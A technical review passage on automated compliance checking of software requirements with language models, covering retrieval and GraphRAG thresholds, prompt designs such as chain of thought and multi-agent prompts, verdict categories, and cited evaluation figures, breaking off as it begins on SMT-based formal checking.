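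Next they extract the glossary, so that the documents' technical terms become part of the graph, and split the documents into passages. A language model then reads each passage with a prompt that contains a few examples. The model lists every article, standard and requirement it finds, with a name and a description. It also lists related pairs, explains each relationship and gives it a numerical strength. Because the model can miss items in a long passage, the system repeats the extraction to catch them. Shorter passages reduce this problem but need more calls to the model.

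The articles, standards and requirements become the nodes of the graph, and the relationships become links, weighted by strength. (Masoudifard and colleagues describe the links as undirected but later list direction as part of what the search uses.) An algorithm then groups the nodes into communities, whose members have more links to each other than to the rest of the graph. The communities in the broker's graph include "Articles", "Security Requirements" and "Broker Application Requirements". The language model writes a report on each community, with a title, a summary, an importance rating from 0 to 10 and five to ten findings.

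The search favours nodes with many connections and follows the stronger links first. Originally, the system also ranked the groups within each community by fixed measures such as the number of connections, which placed small groups with just the right information too low. Masoudifard and colleagues changed the ranking to depend on the words in the query, and added a similarity threshold to let in groups only indirectly related to the query. This change seems necessary, since an obscure article with few connections binds the broker as much as a central one does.

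Their method adapts GraphRAG, a Microsoft design. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Enhanced Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Functional Requirements Extraction* (Rathnayake and Slotkienė, 2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers found community summaries beat plain search on broad questions about a whole collection, but got different results on narrow factual ones. Checking a requirement is mostly a narrow question. A summary that mentions "synchronization despite power-on skew" but omits the 2.5 seconds would be accurate but useless for checking requirement 008.

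### When the graph adds noise

Rathnayake and Slotkienė compared plain RAG with graph search on a different task, extracting software requirements from seven healthcare documents. They used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Their graph search finds three starting nodes by similarity. From each one, it follows links for up to two steps and adds at most three more nodes.

In their first graph, 97% of all possible links existed. Almost every node was two steps from every other, so following links was little better than picking nodes at random. They then kept only terms from a list of healthcare and compliance vocabulary and dropped every node with fewer than two links. Dropping those nodes alone cut the graph from 766 nodes to 451. They found that this cleaning affected the quality of the extracted requirements more than the choice between plain RAG and a graph did. Without it, using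 a graph made the noise worse. The study covered only seven documents and did not involve finding violations, but any graph that a language model builds by listing relationships probably has the same problem if it isn't cleaned.

*Method of Requirements Compliance Validation based on Graph RAG*, a master's thesis by Čenys at Vilnius University, comes closer to compliance checking. It checks the requirements for a new feature of a VPN product against the project's own documentation. The graph has nodes for documents, passages and entities. Each passage links to its document, the next passage and the entities it mentions, so the search can move between passages that share an entity and still return the original wording. Company specialists supplied the main list of entities and a language model added to it, which should reduce noise.

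Čenys reports F1 scores of 0.852 for content compliance, 0.974 for semantic compliance and 0.903 for data compliance. The method tends to be too strict, and Čenys recommends it for screening requirements before a person reviews them. However, Čenys had made the search easier by discarding documents that did not support any of the requirements and removing tables from the rest, although many standards put their limits in tables. The scores also come from the best of many configurations. Čenys and Slotkienė (2026), in *GraphRAG-Driven Compliance Validation of Software Requirements*, likewise report that accuracy improved when they adjusted the graph settings and the prompts.

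### The search for requirement 008

Masoudifard and colleagues show what their search returns for the altered version of requirement 008, with its skew of 3.5 seconds. The query asks for content "directly related" to the requirement. These are the five passages that it should find, with their similarity scores:

| Passage | What it requires | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3.2.18 | Start-up can synchronize all working processors despite "this skew" | 0.95 |
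| 3.1.6 | The system powers up without synchronization errors despite a skew of up to 2.5 seconds | 0.92 |
| 3.3.2.12 | Start-up synchronizes its processor with the other working ones | 0.85 |
| 3.3.2.19 | Start-up tests that all four processors are synchronized | 0.78 |
| 3.3.11.2 | The control flow of the four processors is similar, if not identical | 0.70 |

Only passage 3.1.6 contains a number, and it ranks second. The top passage refers to "this skew" without saying how long it is. With a threshold of 0.93, the model would receive only the top passage, which is clearly about the right subject, and could not detect that 2.5 had become 3.5. The same would happen if the model received the passages one at a time, because "this skew" is meaningless without the sentence it refers to.

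The search found the right rule despite the wrong number. Similarity depends mostly on the subject, and a requirement that breaks a rule is usually about the same subject as the rule. A high similarity score is therefore no evidence of compliance. For example, "the system shall notify the customer" and "the system shall not notify the customer" would probably have a very high similarity score.

### Choosing the threshold

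To choose a threshold, Masoudifard and colleagues measured coverage, which is the recall of the search alone:

coverage = correct reference texts retrieved / all correct reference texts.

Coverage was calculated at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, over 206 requirements from the two test sets combined. A higher threshold makes the search stricter, so it cannot increase coverage. Graph-RAG with GPT-4o had the highest coverage at every threshold. Graph-RAG with GPT-4o-mini had slightly lower coverage but still beat plain RAG at the higher thresholds.

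This comparison is fair only if a score of 0.7 means the same thing in both searches. Masoudifard and colleagues do not name the similarity measure used for the graph. If that measure tends to give higher scores than the embedding model, Graph-RAG would keep more passages at the same threshold and have higher coverage for that reason alone. Comparing the two searches when they return the same number of passages would be fairer.

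High coverage is also easy to get, since a search that returns everything has 100% coverage. Such a search also returns irrelevant text, which the coverage curve does not show. Masoudifard and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 because higher thresholds lost too much and lower ones caused problems with context and precision. At 0.7 the search keeps at least four of the five passages for requirement 008, and the fifth scores exactly 0.7.

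They chose this value using the same requirements on which they then tested the system, so the test doesn't show how well 0.7 would work on a new specification. Etezadi and colleagues give an idea of how much this can matter. They tested an older method that links requirements to HIPAA provisions by looking for typical words. Its F2 was 17% with a threshold chosen on other projects, but would have been about 38% with the best threshold in hindsight.

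Their own classifier, Kashif, is less sensitive. Etezadi and colleagues took the best of the 38 embedding models and trained it further on pairs of requirements and provisions, so that linked pairs moved towards a similarity of 1 and unlinked pairs towards 0. They trained it on all but one project at a time and tested it on the one left out, nine times in all. The nine projects contain 165 correct links to ten provisions. This table compares four ways of setting the threshold:

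| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 49.3% | 67.3% | 62.7% |
| Best value on the training projects | 68.1% | 56.9% | 58.5% |
| Average similarity to unlinked requirements | 21.7% | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Largest gap between scores | 7.9% | 80.0% | 28.3% |

The last method sorts the provisions by their similarity to the requirement and keeps those above the largest drop in score. If the scores are 0.98, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the largest drop is from 0.7 to 0.3, so the system keeps the first two provisions. The cutoff adapts to each requirement, but the method always keeps at least one provision, which is a bad idea when most requirements have none. It found 132 of the 165 links and added 1,531 wrong ones.

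A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave the best F2. The thresholds chosen on the training projects ranged from 0.46 to 0.91, even though any two of the training sets shared most of their projects. This much variation probably reflects chance features of the data, so I would not assume that 0.7 suits another company's documents without testing it on them.

### A rule that the search misses

For a system that has to find the rule and then judge the requirement, the overall recall is

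overall recall = retrieval recall × judging recall.

Retrieval recall is the share of violations for which the search returns the violated rule, and judging recall is the share of those that the model then flags. Overall recall is the product of the two, so if both are 90%, it is 81%. A better model can improve only judging recall.

The published confusion matrices allow a rough split for the GPT-4o system. In each test set it labelled two violations "irrelevant". If this means that the search found nothing for them, and that it found the right rule for all the others, then

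X-38: 52/54 × 51/52 = 96.3% × 98.1% = 94.4%

Broker: 66/68 × 60/66 = 97.1% × 90.9% = 88.2%.

On these assumptions, the search did equally well in both sets, and most of the broker's missed violations came from the judging step. The true retrieval recall could be lower, because the search may sometimes have returned a related but wrong passage.

It could also be lower for real violations. Masoudifard and colleagues argue that altering the requirements did not affect the search, since the documents are authentic. That is plausible when only a number changes, such as 2.5 to 3.5, but less convincing when something is omitted. The taxi app's requirement to collect personal information has no consent step, so it shares few words with the provision on consent. Two thirds of the links that Kashif missed in the HIPAA set were missed because the similarity was too low.

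Reviewers also have trouble noticing when the search misses a rule. The model explains its judgment of each requirement and rule it compares, so a reviewer could read the explanation behind a wrong judgment. If the search finds no rules for a requirement, there is no explanation to read, and the requirement looks like one to which no rule applies.

### When the law and the requirement use different words

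The HIPAA test is fairly easy because it has only ten provisions, which cover technical matters such as automatic logoff and encryption. Etezadi and colleagues therefore made a harder linking test from 26 GDPR provisions and four requirements documents, including the one for KeePass.

Kashif's recall fell from 67% on HIPAA to 15% on the GDPR, where its F2 was 13.5%. Without the extra training, the same embedding model found 3 of the 251 links. The GDPR is written in general terms and the requirements are specific, so textual similarity is a poor guide to which provisions apply. For example, one requirement states that a user's profile must include at least one charging point. This looks purely functional, but a charging point can reveal who users are and where they live, so the provision on consent applies. Finding that link requires an inference about what the data reveals, which cosine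 similarity does not capture.

Etezadi and colleagues then dropped the search. In their prompt, RICE_LRT, they give GPT-4o short descriptions of all 26 provisions, five example requirements with the correct links and the reasons for them, and the requirement to analyse. They tell the model to consider indirect connections, to include even provisions that are unlikely to apply, and to choose at least one. Recall rose to 84% and F2 to 61%. Precision was only 29%, partly because the model had to choose a provision even when none applied.

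On average the model suggested 9.5% of the 26 provisions, or about two and a half per requirement. An analyst who read only those would see 84% of the correct links, which is a good result if the alternative is to read every provision for every requirement. The model would be less satisfactory as the first stage of a violation checker, because the other 16% of the correct links would never reach the judging step.

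Most of the improvement seems to come from the prompt. The researchers also tried a RAG method from earlier work, which retrieves the most similar provisions and prompts GPT-4o about each one separately. Keeping the top 13 of the 26 provisions lost 12.6%, presumably of the correct ones, so they kept all 26. Even then, recall was only 14%. They had prompted GPT-4o to judge whether the requirement and the provision were linked, and it usually missed indirect links. The low recall came from these judgements, so better retrieval would not have helped.

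### What retrieval adds when the model already knows the rules

Language models learn much about well-known standards during training, so retrieval may add little for those. A master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis in the Information Security* (Mariyanayagam, 2026), tested this with 93 information security risks from a Swedish software company. An expert had matched each risk to a control in the ISO/IEC 27002 security standard and to a clause in the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA's guidance on the NIS2 directive. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, had to name the right clause. Finding the rule that applies to a security risk is much the same problem as finding the one that applies to a software requirement.

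Each model ran once without retrieval and once with it. The search combined embeddings with BM25, a keyword method that gives more weight to rare words. It passed the five best-matching clauses to the model, which had to choose one.

| Rules and model | Right from memory | Right clause among the five | Right with retrieval | Right when the clause was among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, GPT-5.1 | 43.0% | 95.7% | 79.6% | 83% |
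| ISO, Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.0% | 95.7% | 84.9% | 89% |
| ENISA, GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63.4% | 33.3% | 53% |
| ENISA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 63.4% | 35.5% | 56% |

The last column is the fourth divided by the third. Retrieval nearly doubled GPT-5.1's accuracy on the ISO standard but did not improve Claude's, which was already high without it. On the ENISA guidance, published in June 2025, neither model identified any clause correctly without retrieval. This test is harsh because it requires the exact clause number, which a model can't work out from general knowledge of the subject if the document wasn't in its training data. On the ISO standard, GPT-5.1 often got the subject right but the number wrong, naming a neighbouring control from the right family in 40% of all cases.

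The ENISA rows matter most for anyone checking requirements against a new or obscure regulation, such as an Iranian trading rule, which is more like the ENISA guidance than like a famous ISO standard. Retrieval was essential for the ENISA guidance, but the search missed the right clause for more than a third of the risks. For almost half of the rest, the models chose the wrong clause from the list.

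Mariyanayagam also had the models judge whether the company's measures satisfied the clause fully, partly or not at all. GPT-5.1's headline accuracy was 98.9% with retrieval and 78.5% without. But this score also counts a neighbouring answer as correct, so a program that always answered "partly" would get 100%. When only the exact answer counted, retrieval raised accuracy from 59.1% to 65.6%. Even with retrieval, GPT-5.1 never answered "fully", although the measures were adequate for 31 of the 93 risks, so it raised a false alarm on all 31.

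### Searching in the other direction

A search that starts from a requirement can only find rules that are similar to a requirement in the specification. If a regulation requires an audit log and the specification never mentions one, the search will miss that rule. Roman and colleagues avoid this in CTRAG by starting from the rules. Their data contain 240 questions based on regulations, such as whether staff have assigned roles for responding to security incidents. For each question, the system searches the company's 45 documents for evidence, and a language model answers "compliant", "non-compliant" or "no evidence".

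Like "irrelevant" in the X-38 test, "no evidence" means that the search found nothing useful. Masoudifard and colleagues do not flag the requirement in that case, while Roman and colleagues treat a lack of evidence as non-compliance, reasoning that a company that meets a rule would normally have written it down. A failed search in CTRAG therefore produces a false alarm, which somebody can look into, instead of a missed violation.

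This decision has a large effect on the scores. Before the merger, the best configuration, GPT-4 with short passages and worked examples, found only 55% of the non-compliant cases. After the merger, its recall was 85%, its precision 72% and its F1 78%. These percentages are consistent with 64 of 75 cases found and 25 false alarms among 108 compliant controls. That makes 183 controls, fewer than the 240 the paper describes. The 75 cases appear to combine 40 non-compliant controls with 35 for which the documents contained no evidence, so the 85% covers missing evidence as well as violations identifiable in the text.

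QUARE's compliance check applies the same idea to a specification by searching for the requirements closest to each clause. Starting from the rule is better for finding a missing requirement, while starting from the requirement is better for finding a wrong number. A system that starts from the rule also needs a way to exclude rules that do not apply to software, or it will flag every one of them.

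### Do long prompts make retrieval unnecessary?

Many current models can read hundreds of pages at once, so a team could put the whole regulation in the prompt and skip the search. This is an obvious thing to try for small sets of rules. RICE_LRT did it with 26 short descriptions and an older model, and it worked far better than similarity. The broker's 30 articles would probably fit in one prompt too. Masoudifard and colleagues compare Graph-RAG only with plain RAG, so their results do not show whether either search was better than giving GPT-4o all the articles.

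Mariyanayagam gives two reasons for preferring retrieval to giving the model whole documents, though the thesis does not test the alternative. The first is that whole documents stop fitting when a company has to check against several sets of rules at once. This matters less as models accept longer texts. The second is that an auditor wants to see which passage led to each finding. This reason seems weaker, because a model given the whole regulation can also quote the clause it relied on, and a program can check that the quotation appears in the regulation.

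A better reason is that models may use long texts poorly. Mariyanayagam cites several studies that found this. One, on Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma, found that a model's internal layers could locate the relevant information even when its answer failed to use it. Another found that length alone reduced performance even when the right passage was there, and that having the model repeat the evidence before answering helped. Roman and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. GPT-4's F1 fell from 78% to 67% when they lengthened the four passages in each prompt from 800 to 3,000 characters each. These results come from older models, and newer ones may well handle long texts better. A team can find out by running both versions of the system on its own documents.

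Without a search step, the model itself has to decide which rules apply, and it can miss a rule it has been shown, as GPT-4o did with 16% of the GDPR links. The search also keeps unrelated pairs out of the judging step, which matters in the system of Masoudifard and colleagues because its prompt offers only two verdicts. If somebody ran that prompt on all 3,180 of the broker's possible pairs, the model would have to pick one of the two verdicts for thousands of pairs in which the requirement and the article are unrelated. Even at the 3% false alarm rate for compliant X-38 pairs, that would mean about a hundred false alarms. A system without a search step therefore needs a third verdict, "does not apply", and a test of how often the model gives it wrongly.

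## How the model decides whether a requirement breaks a rule

Once the search has found a reference text, the language model compares the requirement with it and gives a verdict. Masoudifard and colleagues wrote three prompts for this step, each making GPT-4o write more analysis than the last. The longest prompt had the highest F1 on both test sets. But newer models do much of this analysis without being told to, so it is less clear that a long prompt is still worth using.

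### The direct question

The shortest prompt contains the requirement, the reference text and a few instructions. The model must check whether the reference text fully addresses the requirement, look for inconsistencies or violations, and answer "Conforms" or "Violates" with a short explanation.

Two details of the prompt could cause mistakes. The instruction to check whether the reference text "fully addresses" the requirement reverses the comparison. The model should check whether the requirement does everything that the rule demands. A requirement can mention things that a regulation doesn't, such as an internal database, without violating anything. The prompt also puts the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so unless it reasons beforehand, the explanation comes too late to change the verdict.

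Asking for an explanation can change the model's verdicts. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested this on a related task, judging whether a short program meets a written requirement. When the prompt allowed only yes or no, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs in one benchmark and accepted 2.4% of the faulty ones. When the prompt also requested an explanation after the verdict, it rejected 59% of the correct programs and accepted none of the faulty ones. When the prompt requested a corrected program as well, it rejected 73% of the correct programs. The longer prompts therefore helped GPT-4o catch a few more faults but caused many more false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct programs rose less, from 26% to 36%, and one of the open models accepted more faulty programs when asked for an explanation.

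### Purpose, action and conditions

The second prompt uses chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-4o splits both the requirement and the reference text into a purpose, an action, and conditions or constraints. It then compares the corresponding parts and describes how far each pair aligns or conflicts. Masoudifard and colleagues describe a last step that turns these comparisons into a verdict, but the prompts in their appendix end with the comparisons, so another team would have to guess the wording of that step.

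The altered version of requirement 008, which has a power-on skew of 3.5 seconds, illustrates the method. The paper does not include the model's answer for this requirement, so the steps in the table are worked out by hand, using passage 3.1.6 as the rule.

| Part | Altered requirement 008 | Passage 3.1.6 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Get the processors in step at start-up | Start up without synchronization errors | Aligned |
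| Action | Synchronize the group of processors | Complete power-up and initialization | Partially aligned, since synchronizing is only part of starting up |
| Conditions | A skew of 3.5 seconds | A skew of at most 2.5 seconds | Different numbers |

The advantage is that the number gets its own line. A model that compares whole sentences may match them because both are about synchronizing processors after a skew, and miss a difference in the number. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar weakness when they used GPT-4o-mini to look for contradictions between passages from different documents. It typically missed pairs that were identical except for one name or number. Its output would mention the difference but treat it as immaterial.

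### Which way the limit runs

Although the numbers in the table differ, the altered requirement complies with the rule if it covers any skew up to 3.5 seconds, because it is then stricter than the rule. The "maximum" of 2.5 seconds in the passage is the largest skew the system must handle, and a system may handle more. A model could easily misread it as a limit on what the system may handle, and flag the requirement because 3.5 is higher.

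One question settles most cases of this kind. Could somebody build software that satisfies the requirement and still breaks the rule? If so, the requirement is too weak. The direction then depends on what the number limits:

| Rule | Too weak | Stricter than necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Cope with a skew of up to 2.5 seconds | Up to 1.5 seconds | Up to 3.5 seconds |
| Respond within 5 milliseconds | Within 50 milliseconds | Within 3 milliseconds |
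| Keep records for at least 5 years | At least 3 years | At least 7 years |

The rule in the last row is made up, but it shows why a stricter requirement still deserves some attention. Keeping personal records for seven years may satisfy this rule but break another that limits how long a company can hold them. Similarly, an engineer would probably want to know why a specification says 3.5 seconds when the document above it says 2.5, but that is a question about the design and should not be labeled a violation.

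None of the three prompts distinguishes limits that are stricter than the regulation's from limits that are looser. Their categories are alignment, partial alignment and conflict, and a stricter limit doesn't clearly belong in any of these. Models make mistakes about limits even when the text is clear. When Jin and Chen sorted the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs, 13% were false claims about boundaries, such as confusing "less than" with "at most". A short program would compare two numbers more reliably, once someone had specified whether a higher or lower number breaks the rule.

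### Three agents and an arbiter

In their third prompt, "Tree of Thought", Masoudifard and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to play three agents and an arbiter. In the first round, each agent splits the two texts into purpose, action and conditions, and the arbiter combines the best parts of their answers. In the second round, the agents compare the parts and the arbiter merges their comparisons. In the third, each agent answers "Conforms" or "Violates" and the arbiter makes the final decision.

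The prompt tells the agents to work independently, but they can't really do so, because GPT-4o writes all their answers in a single reply. When it writes Agent B's analysis, it has Agent A's in its context and may repeat the same mistake. Three separate calls would give more independent analyses.

Another weakness is that each round after the first receives only the arbiter's summary of the previous one. The printed prompt for the second round includes the arbiter's breakdown but not the original requirement or passage, and the third includes only the comparison. If the arbiter shortens "a maximum 2.5-second skew" to "a skew of 2.5 seconds" in the first round, the later rounds lose the word "maximum" unless the system also keeps the earlier messages.

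The compliance prompt takes its name from *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), but the two methods are quite different. *Tree of Thoughts* treats solving a problem as a search. The model proposes several next steps and judges how promising each one is, and a search algorithm decides which to follow. The algorithm can look ahead and can go back to an earlier step when a path fails. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) treats the strategy for exploring the tree, such as depth-first or breadth-first search, as a separate component. The compliance prompt has no such strategy. It produces three versions, merges them into one and never returns to a version that it dropped.

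A real tree might be useful for requirement 008. One branch could use the reading "any skew up to 3.5 seconds" and another "exactly 3.5 seconds". The two readings would lead to different verdicts, so the system could flag the wording as ambiguous. That would help an engineer more than a confident answer based on one reading.

The committee prompt had the highest F1 for every combination of search method and model that Masoudifard and colleagues tried. Their experiment doesn't show whether the agents, the arbiter or just the extra text the model generated raised the score. Running the chain-of-thought prompt three times and taking the majority verdict would have been a good comparison.

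### When neither verdict fits

The search probably assigns the "irrelevant" label in the published results, which would mean the model cannot label a passage it receives as not applicable. A passage can cover the same subject as a requirement but contain no rule that applies to it, in which case both "Conforms" and "Violates" are wrong.

Neutral pairs, where the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, produced a large share of the false alarms in the study by Zahweh and colleagues. On a set of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini reported a contradiction in 31% of neutral pairs, compared with 11% of pairs where the evidence supported the claim. On another set, made up of everyday sentences, 19 of the 20 false alarms were on neutral pairs.

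A "does not apply" verdict would give the model a correct answer for requirements that the rule does not cover. A "cannot tell" verdict would also be useful, for example when the model receives a passage that refers to "this skew" but not the passage that gives the skew's length.

### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

A model can also reach a correct verdict without using the rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested for this by changing only the rule. They asked five open models, the largest of which was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, to decide whether the conduct in a described case complied with a regulation or a platform's policy. Deleting the rule changed only 5.3% of the verdicts, replacing "must" with "must not" changed 7.0%, and substituting a rule from an unrelated field changed 8.2%. Four of the models were right about 90% of the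 time with the rule, and deleting it changed their accuracy by less than four percentage points.

This is less serious than it sounds, because many of the cases were probably so clear that a model could guess the answer from the facts alone. In the cases where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, Sadhu and colleagues found that substituting another rule changed between 73% and 100% of the verdicts. Their standard prompt also cut off each rule after 300 characters, so the decisive words may sometimes have been missing from the start. On a set of contract clauses, where the two texts are more closely connected, changes to the rule altered about 32% of Llama 3.3's verdicts. A requirement and its reference text probably resemble the contract clauses more than the cases.

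Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before deciding did not significantly improve any of the five, and it lowered the accuracy of one by 2.8 points on the cases where it should have helped most. The prompt that asked for a quotation also contained the full rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quoting.

The test is worth copying because it needs no labels. A team could change the 2.5 seconds in passage 3.1.6 to 4.5 and run the check again. A requirement to cope with skews of up to 3.5 seconds should now violate the passage. If the verdict stays at "Conforms", the model is not comparing the numbers.

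### Whole documents or single statements

A system could give the model both documents and have it list every problem, instead of judging one pair at a time. *MCeT* (Ahmed, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on a different task, checking sequence diagrams against the requirements they should represent. A sequence diagram shows, in order, the messages that people and parts of a system send one another. In this task, the requirements correspond to the regulation in compliance checking, and the diagram corresponds to the requirement specification.

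The researchers used 76 diagrams that an older OpenAI model had drawn from requirements, together with lists of the problems that experienced engineers had found in them. GPT-4o-mini checked each diagram in three ways, and two of the researchers judged whether its findings were correct.

| Check | Findings | True | Precision | Share of the engineers' problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole diagram against all requirements | 134 | 78 | 0.58 | 34% |
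| Each message against all requirements | 505 | 254 | 0.50 | 32% |
| Whole diagram against each requirement statement | 885 | 764 | 0.86 | 59% |
| All three together | 1,524 | 1,096 | 0.72 | 68% |
| All three, after a cross-check | 1,155 | 938 | 0.81 | 65% |

When the model compared everything at once, it missed details. In one case it reported that a diagram left out a step that was there. Splitting the requirements into single statements helped a lot, but splitting the diagram into single messages did not. A message often depends on what surrounds it, and the model would report that a message lacked a condition even though the diagram placed the message inside that condition. Checking messages one by one also can't reveal that a message is missing.

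For compliance checking, this suggests splitting the regulation into single obligations and comparing each one with as much of the specification as it might concern. The system of Masoudifard and colleagues instead starts with one requirement and compares it with the regulatory passages that resemble it. That is closer to checking single messages, though the model is given far less text at once than in the diagram study.

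### Passages with several claims

A single requirement can contain several claims. If the broker's account requirement broke a rule about notifying customers, the violation would be in the error field, among several harmless statements.

Zahweh and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o-mini detects contradictions when a passage makes several claims. They compared passages from 300 Wikipedia pages with new passages of one to six claims, at most one of which was false. Adding claims barely reduced the share of contradictions the model caught, from 85.3% with one claim to 84.3% with six. But precision fell from 92% to 82%, because each additional claim gave the model another chance to flag a contradiction that wasn't there.

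A second prompt, meant to make the model stricter, did much worse. It required the model to confirm, before reporting a contradiction, that both passages were about the same thing, period and attribute, and that their values excluded each other. With six claims, the model's recall dropped from 86% to 52%. The researchers attribute this to the format, because it commits the model to a single pair of claims.

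The chain-of-thought prompt for requirements has a similar format, with one line each for the purpose, the action and the conditions. This is probably enough for a one-sentence X-38 requirement. For the broker's account requirement, a model might write "check the account against the database" as the action and leave out what happens when the connection fails. Splitting such a requirement into single claims and judging each separately would avoid this, but the model would need to see the whole requirement as context.

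### A second look at the flags

The last row of the diagram table comes from a cross-check, a second pass over the findings. The cross-check treats the check of single requirement statements as the most reliable, so any statement that passed that check counts as correct. The model then receives these statements as the work of a "senior engineer" and the findings of the other two checks as the work of a "junior engineer". It discards any finding that conflicts with a correct statement.

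The cross-check raised precision from 0.72 to 0.81 by removing 211 false findings, but it also removed 158 true ones. In one example, the diagram showed a message going from a patient back to the patient instead of to a website. The check of single messages flagged this error. The check of single statements confirmed only that the diagram contained the message, so it reported no error, and the cross-check discarded the true finding.

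The gain in precision looks less impressive given that the cross-check applied only to the two less reliable checks, which had produced 639 findings, about half of them true. It removed 69% of their false findings and 48% of their true ones. Removing the same number of findings from those two checks at random would have raised the overall precision to about 0.78.

The cross-check may do more harm than good with better models. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the test on eight diagrams with other models. With GPT-4o, the cross-check removed nine true findings and two false ones. With DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, it removed 30 true findings and 10 false ones. Eight diagrams are too few to be sure, but the researchers recommend leaving out the cross-check for safety-critical systems, where losing a true finding matters more than keeping a false one.

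A second pass over the flags can't improve recall, because the flags don't include the violations the model missed. To find those, the second pass would have to re-examine some of the pairs the model passed as compliant.

### Confidence scores

If each flag came with a confidence score, reviewers could start with the most certain flags, or a team could set a threshold to trade precision against recall. Zahweh and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each verdict and accepted every contradiction above 0.40. They set the threshold low because a person would review each flag and a missed contradiction seemed worse than a false alarm.

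The confidence threshold had no effect because the model gave every contradiction it reported, including the false ones, a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99 on both sets of sentence pairs. In one set, only 79% of the reported contradictions were real, so a reviewer who took 0.85 as the lowest chance of being right would have been misled. A threshold of 0.9 would presumably have removed some flags, but that helps only if the false ones tend to have lower scores. The study covers a single model, and others may do better, but any model's confidence scores need to be tested on labelled pairs before they are used.

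An alternative is to count votes across repeated answers. Ahmed and colleagues had the model answer each prompt five times and kept the problems that appeared in about half the answers. The number of answers that contain a flag could also serve as a rough score, giving some indication of how stable the verdict is, though not of whether it is right.

### Do elaborate prompts still help?

GPT-4o reasoned before answering only when a prompt made it, but the newest models usually reason without being told to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) note in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. Models with reasoning switched off often write out their working even when the prompt forbids it.

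The benefit of a chain-of-thought prompt is hard to measure when a model reasons without being asked. On competition mathematics, such a prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, by only 2.7 points over a request for the answer alone. But the model ignored that request and answered at length 79% of the time. When the researchers began the answer for it and stopped it after a few words, the gain was 16.0 points. Reasoning therefore helped a lot, but the model usually did it without a chain-of-thought prompt. Similarly, *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that explicit chain-of-thought prompts bring reasoning models minimal benefit.

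Imposing a particular form of reasoning can even lower a model's accuracy. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, worked examples written by people. It solved at most 74% of a set of school problems with the examples and 84% without them. This is weak evidence about current models because Mathstral dates from 2024.

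Results on software documents are more mixed. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 to find trace links from the Rust programming language project's goals and task descriptions to its developers' discussions. Each model had to name the five most relevant discussion fragments. The table shows the share that people accepted as correct.

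| Model and document | Direct prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, goals | 64% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, goals | 53% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5, task descriptions | 78% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1, task descriptions | 67% | 62% |

Chain-of-thought prompting did better in three of the four comparisons. But there were only nine cases, each run once, so every percentage is out of about 45 links, and the differences range from two to nine links. The longer chain-of-thought prompt also included an instruction to identify supporting evidence, which may have helped more than the instruction to work step by step.

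The benefit of dividing up the task seems clearer for reasoning models. On the eight diagrams, DeepSeek-R1 found 7 of the engineers' 14 problems when it compared whole documents, and 12 when it used all three checks, before the cross-check. Its written reasoning showed that it was already trying to go through the requirements one at a time, but less thoroughly than a program that gives it each one separately. The average time per diagram, however, rose from 8 minutes to 55.

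More detailed prompts do not always improve results. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models write compliance documents rather than judge them. For data protection assessments, whose format the law leaves fairly open, the most detailed prompt made most models more consistent. For battery passports, which must follow a strict technical format, 98% of files were valid when the prompt contained the regulation, but only 5% were valid when it also included a full template and other guidance.

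None of these studies tested a current reasoning model on requirements and regulations, so a team would have to compare prompts on its own labelled pairs. The prompt probably doesn't need to tell such a model to think step by step or play three agents. It still has to define a violation, state which side of a limit is allowed, and specify the answer when the rule does not apply, because the model can't work out the team's decisions on these points by reasoning.

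## Turning rules into code or logic before comparing

With the prompts described so far, the language model does the whole comparison. The model can instead translate the rule, the requirement or both into code or formal logic, and an ordinary program can then compare them. The program gives the same answer every time, and a person can inspect the formulas behind it. But the translation still comes from a language model, and the program can't check it for accuracy.

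ALICE, an early hybrid system that Gärtner and Göhlich published in 2024, uses a program for only part of the work of finding contradictions between requirements. A grammar-based program splits each requirement into conditions and effects. The system then follows a decision tree of seven questions, such as whether two conditions can occur together, and GPT-3, a forerunner of GPT-4o, answers the ones that depend on meaning. On 1,071 pairs of requirements from an electric bus project, ALICE found 60% of the contradictions with a precision of 94%, while GPT-3 alone found none. One false alarm arose because GPT-3 failed to recognize that "above" and "below" a limit exclude each other, a mistake that a program could not make if it had both conditions as formulas.

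### The skew limit as a formula

Many newer systems use an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values make a set of logical and arithmetic statements all true. If such values exist, the set is satisfiable and the solver returns an example. If not, the set is unsatisfiable and the solver can list the statements that clash.

For the X-38, let s be the power-on skew in seconds and let "sync" mean that the processors synchronize. The rule in passage 3.1.6 then becomes

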